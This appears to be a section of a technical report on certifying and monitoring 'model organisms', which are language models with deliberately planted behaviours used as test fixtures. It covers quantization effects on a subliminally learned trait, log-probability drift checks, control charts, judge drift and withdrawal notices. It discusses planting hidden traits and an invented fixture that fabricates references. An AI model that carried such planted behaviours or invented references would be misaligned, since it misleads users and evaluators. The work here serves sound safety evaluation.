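Many companies sell access to Kimi K2, and Moonshot AI found that the model's performance varied between them. Users had no easy way to check a vendor, so Moonshot published a test, as it explained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of requests to the vendor and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader successor that takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor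 servers. It first checks the sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the strange scores users reported. It also includes mathematics problems with very long answers, which can reveal damage from quantization that does not show up in short ones. The issuer of a fixture could offer hosting companies a similar test, using the attached prompts and the certified rates.

Outsiders have compared hosted models with the original weights too. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Their test collects several responses to each prompt from the service and from the weights that Meta released. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is

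(average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the service) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

If the service runs the same model in the same way, this comes to about zero. In trials with ten responses per prompt, the test typically detected a quantized or otherwise altered model about 77% of the time. It flagged 11 of the 31 services, and some of these differed more from Meta's weights than a different model would have.

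A service may be flagged without running a worse model. *DiFR* (2025) compared providers of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and found that Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged from it more than the others did. The cause could be heavy quantization, or a choice that is harmless in ordinary use, such as a different tokenizer or chat template. A different template isn't harmless for a fixture, though, because the planted behaviour may depend on it.

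### Planted behaviours after quantization or further training

These comparisons concern ordinary models. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) directly measured a preference planted through *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love pandas, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned other copies on those sequences. These copies also came to prefer pandas, although their training data never mentioned pandas. For comparison, the researchers trained two more models on text that openly praised pandas, and two controls on numbers from a model without the preference.

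They then asked every model for its favourite animal in 50 ways. The table gives the average probability of the answer "panda" at different levels of quantization. HQQ and NF4 are two methods of rounding the parameters.

| How the model was trained | 16 bits | 8 bits (HQQ) | 4 bits (HQQ) | 4 bits (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On a panda-lover's numbers** | 53–56% | 57% | 61–67% | 28–30% |
| **On text about pandas** | 51% | 52% | 50–52% | 51–53% |
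| **Controls** | 17% | 17% | 17% | 18% |

At 4 bits, one method strengthened the subliminal preference and the other nearly removed it, although their rounding errors differed in size by no more than 4%. When the researchers shuffled HQQ's errors among neighbouring parameters without changing their size, the gap between the models that preferred pandas and the controls ranged from 22% to 158% of its original size, depending on the shuffle. A certificate that covers "4-bit copies" without naming the method would therefore be nearly useless for such a model. Inspecting the parameters wouldn't help either, because both methods preserved over 99% of the change that fine-tuning had made.

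The second row of the table is more reassuring, since most makers of model organisms train on examples that show the behaviour openly. But the models trained on panda text learned so quickly that the researchers stopped them after nine steps, whereas the others had 342. The longer training changed the parameters more, and this, rather than the subliminal method, may have made the preference fragile. Many model organisms have had hundreds of steps of training, so their behaviours may be fragile too. The study also covers only one model and one harmless trait. Until there is more evidence, the issuer should measure each quantized version separately.

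Testers sometimes train a fixture further, for example to see whether a safety method removes the behaviour. This produces a new model that the certificate doesn't cover, and the behaviour can fade even if the new data are unrelated to it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), harmless training eroded a planted behaviour less when the makers had installed it by *midtraining*, an extra stage before the usual fine-tuning. This result comes from a single run. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl-related trait through ten generations of models, and the share of responses that showed it fell from 56% in the first to 21% in the tenth.

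A probe of internal activity still detected the owl trait on every prompt in the tenth generation. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) similarly reports that routine fine-tuning sometimes removed a behaviour that researchers had installed by editing the weights, even though the edit remained. Finding a trace inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model still misbehaves at the certified rate.

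Anyone who retrains a fixture should give the base model the same extra training. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning partly brought back an unwanted behaviour that earlier training had reduced. The behaviour also increased in the original model after the same fine-tuning, so at least part of the rise was a general effect of the fine-tuning rather than a relapse.

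### A cheap check and a periodic behavioural run

It is better to run a very cheap check for any change frequently, and to measure the behaviour itself at longer intervals or when that check detects a change. Running hundreds of trigger prompts every day would be expensive and usually pointless.

The cheap check can use token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

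1. Send the single letter "x" ten times, asking for one token of output, and record the log probabilities.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average the readings for each token on each date, because rounding makes them fluctuate.
4. Calculate *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens.
5. Shuffle the readings between the two dates many times and recalculate *S*. If the real *S* is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, something has changed.

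On five small open models, this method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services in this way for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

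Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in OpenAI's services, including a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 different configuration codes in two months under that same dated model name. The studies cover different periods, and Chauvin and colleagues set their alarm threshold high enough to miss small changes. Still, the results suggest that many of the new codes reflected server changes that barely affected the output.

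The method has some drawbacks for fixtures. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Small changes to an adapter are harder to detect than changes to the whole model. After one training step on one of the small models, the adapter had changed the parameters about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. A missing adapter would be a much larger change, but it might still have little effect on the response to "x" if the planted behaviour has a narrow trigger. The fixed prompts should therefore include several trigger prompts.

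Testers who run the fixture on their own computers can always read the probabilities. If they also use software that removes the effect of batch size, the probabilities should match exactly from day to day, and any difference is worth investigating.

A clean result applies only to the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller provides the genuine model. An alarm can also be unimportant. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measured how faithfully various services reproduced DeepSeek models, and found little detectable connection between its measures and the models' accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. The right response to an alarm is to run the trigger and off-trigger prompts and the base model, and to keep the fixture if the rates haven't moved.

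### Control charts

Each behavioural run will give a slightly different rate. To decide whether a result is unusual, laboratories use a *control chart*, a graph of the results in date order. It has a central line at the expected value and a limit on either side, usually three standard errors away.

Suppose the expected rate is 75% and each run uses 100 new prompts, with one response to each. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/100) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, so limits at three standard errors are 62% and 88%. If nothing has changed, a result will fall outside them by chance about once in 370 runs. With limits at two standard errors, this would happen about once in 22 runs, and a laboratory that tests weekly would have to investigate two or three false alarms a year.

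The number of prompts determines how large a change one run can detect:

| Prompts per run | Lower limit | Chance of detecting a fall to 70% | Chance of detecting a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 62% | About 1 in 20 | About 2 in 3 |
| **400** | 68.5% | About 1 in 4 | Almost certain |

These figures assume independent prompts. As in the acceptance check, reusing the 100 attached prompts with ten responses to each makes the test more sensitive, reducing the standard error to about 1.2 points. The limits are then less than 4 points from the line, and the chart would detect a fall of 5 points almost nine times in ten.

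Once a copy has passed the acceptance check, the tester can set the chart's central line at the average of the first few runs rather than at the certified value. MO-0127's certified value of 75% is uncertain by 8 points and covers five serving setups, so a good copy may settle at 71% on one tester's computer. A chart centred on 75% would then give too many alarms.

A small but lasting change can stay within the limits for months. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest as a possible refinement of their own method, detects such changes sooner by adding up the shortfalls. To look for a fall from 75% to 70%, the tester calculates after each run

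*C*(new) = max(0, *C*(old) + 72.5 − rate)

The rate is in percent, and 72.5 is halfway between 75 and 70. With 100 new prompts per run, a reasonable threshold for raising the alarm is *C* above 17, or about four standard errors.

Suppose that six weekly runs give 71%, 68%, 72%, 67%, 69% and 68%. All are well above the lower limit of 62%, but *C* rises from 1.5 to 6, 6.5, 12, 15.5 and 20, so the sixth run raises the alarm. On average, this chart takes seven or eight runs to detect a fall in the true rate to 70%, while the ordinary chart takes about 20. A second sum, with the signs reversed, would detect a rise.

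### Has the model changed, or the judge?

A change in the judge, which is often a commercial model behind an API, may cause an alarm. If judges change as often as the services that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, a judge has about a one in three chance of changing at least once during a six-month certificate. This estimate is rough because the rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 changes per year at Fireworks.

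A tester can use stored responses to tell the two explanations apart, because their text never changes. The issuer should keep all the responses from the original measurement, with the judge's verdicts and the human labels. After an alarm, the tester gives these responses to the current judge and compares its verdicts with the original ones.

| Responses from the new run | Stored responses, rescored | Likely explanation |
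|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags fewer** | Verdicts as before | The model or its serving setup has changed. |
| **Judge flags fewer** | Judge flags fewer, by about the same amount | The judge has changed. |
| **Judge flags as many as before** | Judge flags fewer | Both have changed: the model misbehaves more often, and the judge misses more of it. |

In the earlier worked example, the judge flagged 720 of 1,000 responses. Imagine that a new run three months later gives only 630. The tester has the current judge rescore the original 1,000 responses, and it flags 638 of them, so most of the fall comes from the judge. The human labels confirm this. The judge now catches only 168 of the 200 responses that people say show the behaviour, down from 190, and still leaves 194 of the 200 clean ones unflagged. Its sensitivity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.84, and the corrected rate for the new run is

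(0.63 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.84 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.60/0.81 ≈ 0.74

The model still misbehaves about 74% of the time, close to the certified 75%. Without the stored responses, the tester would have applied the old correction and estimated 65%.

The tester should compare individual verdicts as well as totals, since a judge that newly flags 50 responses and clears 50 it used to flag has changed without changing the total. Some verdicts will differ by chance, because a judge can vary even at temperature 0. The issuer can find out how many by scoring the responses twice on the day of the original measurement.

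### Expiry dates and renewal

Bond and Carson explain that a new producer of physical reference materials may base the first expiry date on past experience with similar materials. The producer must also set aside enough units in their original packaging and keep measuring them. It fits a line to the results and checks whether the change over time, with its uncertainty, stays within a limit, often the normal variation of results within one laboratory.

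The issuer of a model can keep the original serving setup instead of spare bottles. But a fitted line isn't much use for predicting when the certificate will fail, because a fixture's rate stays the same for months and then jumps when somebody upgrades the software. The issuer should therefore base the expiry date on foreseeable events, such as a company's planned retirement of the judge. If the issuer knows of no such date, six months seems reasonable for a downloadable model, and one month for a model available only through an API.

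Ristea and Mavroudis write that an auditor who can't tell whether a hosted system has changed must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has happened, or accept that any use may involve an uncertified system. Monitoring token probabilities allows the issuer to recertify when something changes, and the expiry date covers changes that monitoring misses.

The table lists suggested ways for an issuer to respond to particular events. The first part of the version number changes when old and new values aren't interchangeable, and the second part changes when they are.

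| Event | What the issuer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **The expiry date approaches** | Runs the attached prompts once on each setup and rescores the stored responses | Version 1.1 with a new date, if the rates agree |
| **A new library version or processor comes into use** | Measures the fixture on it | Version 1.1 with an extra setup, if the rate agrees |
| **The judge's provider retires it** | Measures a new judge's errors on the stored human labels, then repeats the run | Version 1.1 if the corrected rates agree, otherwise 2.0 |
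| **The prompts, system prompt or scoring rule changes** | Repeats the full measurement, because the rate now describes something else | Version 2.0 |
| **Any of the model's own files changes** | Treats the model as a new fixture | New fixture number |
| **A control chart gives an alarm that a repeat run confirms** | Suspends the certificate and looks for the cause | Status "suspended" |

When a certificate expires, the issuer no longer vouches for the label, though the label may still be right. A tester can still use the fixture after measuring it in full. Renewal shouldn't be automatic. If the rate drifts from 75% to 70% and the issuer renews at 70%, then later at 66%, each change may look small while the fixture turns into a different one. The issuer should therefore compare every renewal with the first certificate as well as the latest.

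### Withdrawal notices and earlier results

An issuer that suspects a fault should suspend the certificate at once, then withdraw it if the fault is confirmed or nobody can explain it. Changing the status in the register will warn new users, but people who have already finished their tests have no reason to look there again.

Software security offers a model for reaching them. Ristea and Mavroudis point to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public list of security flaws. Each entry has a permanent number and names the affected software versions, so users can tell whether their own copy has the flaw. A notice for a fixture could work the same way. The example below concerns an invented model that testers can access only through an API.

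| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Notice** | W-0031, 18 September 2026 |
| **Fixture** | MO-0093, certificate version 1.2. Other fixtures are not affected. |
| **Certified behaviour** | Invents references when users ask for sources on AI safety |
| **Fault** | The host replaced the 16-bit model with a 4-bit version at the same address. |
| **Effect** | The trigger rate fell from 68% to 31%. The off-trigger rate did not change. |
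| **Dates** | Last good behavioural run on 1 September. Token probabilities changed on 15 September between 13:00 and 14:00. A behavioural run confirmed the fall on 16 September. |
| **Earlier results** | Results from before 13:00 on 15 September remain valid. Please discard later ones. |
| **Replacement** | None. The host no longer offers the 16-bit version. |

Without the hourly check, the issuer would know from the behavioural runs only that the change happened between 1 and 16 September, and users would have to discard two weeks of results that were probably sound.

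The notice is useful only if testers can find the affected results. They should record the fixture's number, the certificate version, the serving setup and the date with every result, and publish the outcome for each fixture as well as the total. The register could also let testers list their studies under the fixtures they used, so the issuer knows whom to contact.

Suppose a team reported that its tool caught 15 of 20 model organisms (75%), and a notice later invalidates two of the 20. The corrected figure is 15 of 18 (83%) if the tool missed both, 14 of 18 (78%) if it caught one, and 13 of 18 (72%) if it caught both. If the team published only the total, and not the result for each model organism, it has to go back to its records to find out which figure is correct.

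The team shouldn't count the two models as extra controls, because a model that invents references in 31% of its responses still has the behaviour, even if it shows it too rarely to be a good positive example. If the study compared several tools, the team has to remove the two models from every tool's results and check whether the ranking still holds. With only 18 fixtures left, it may be better to repeat the test on replacements.
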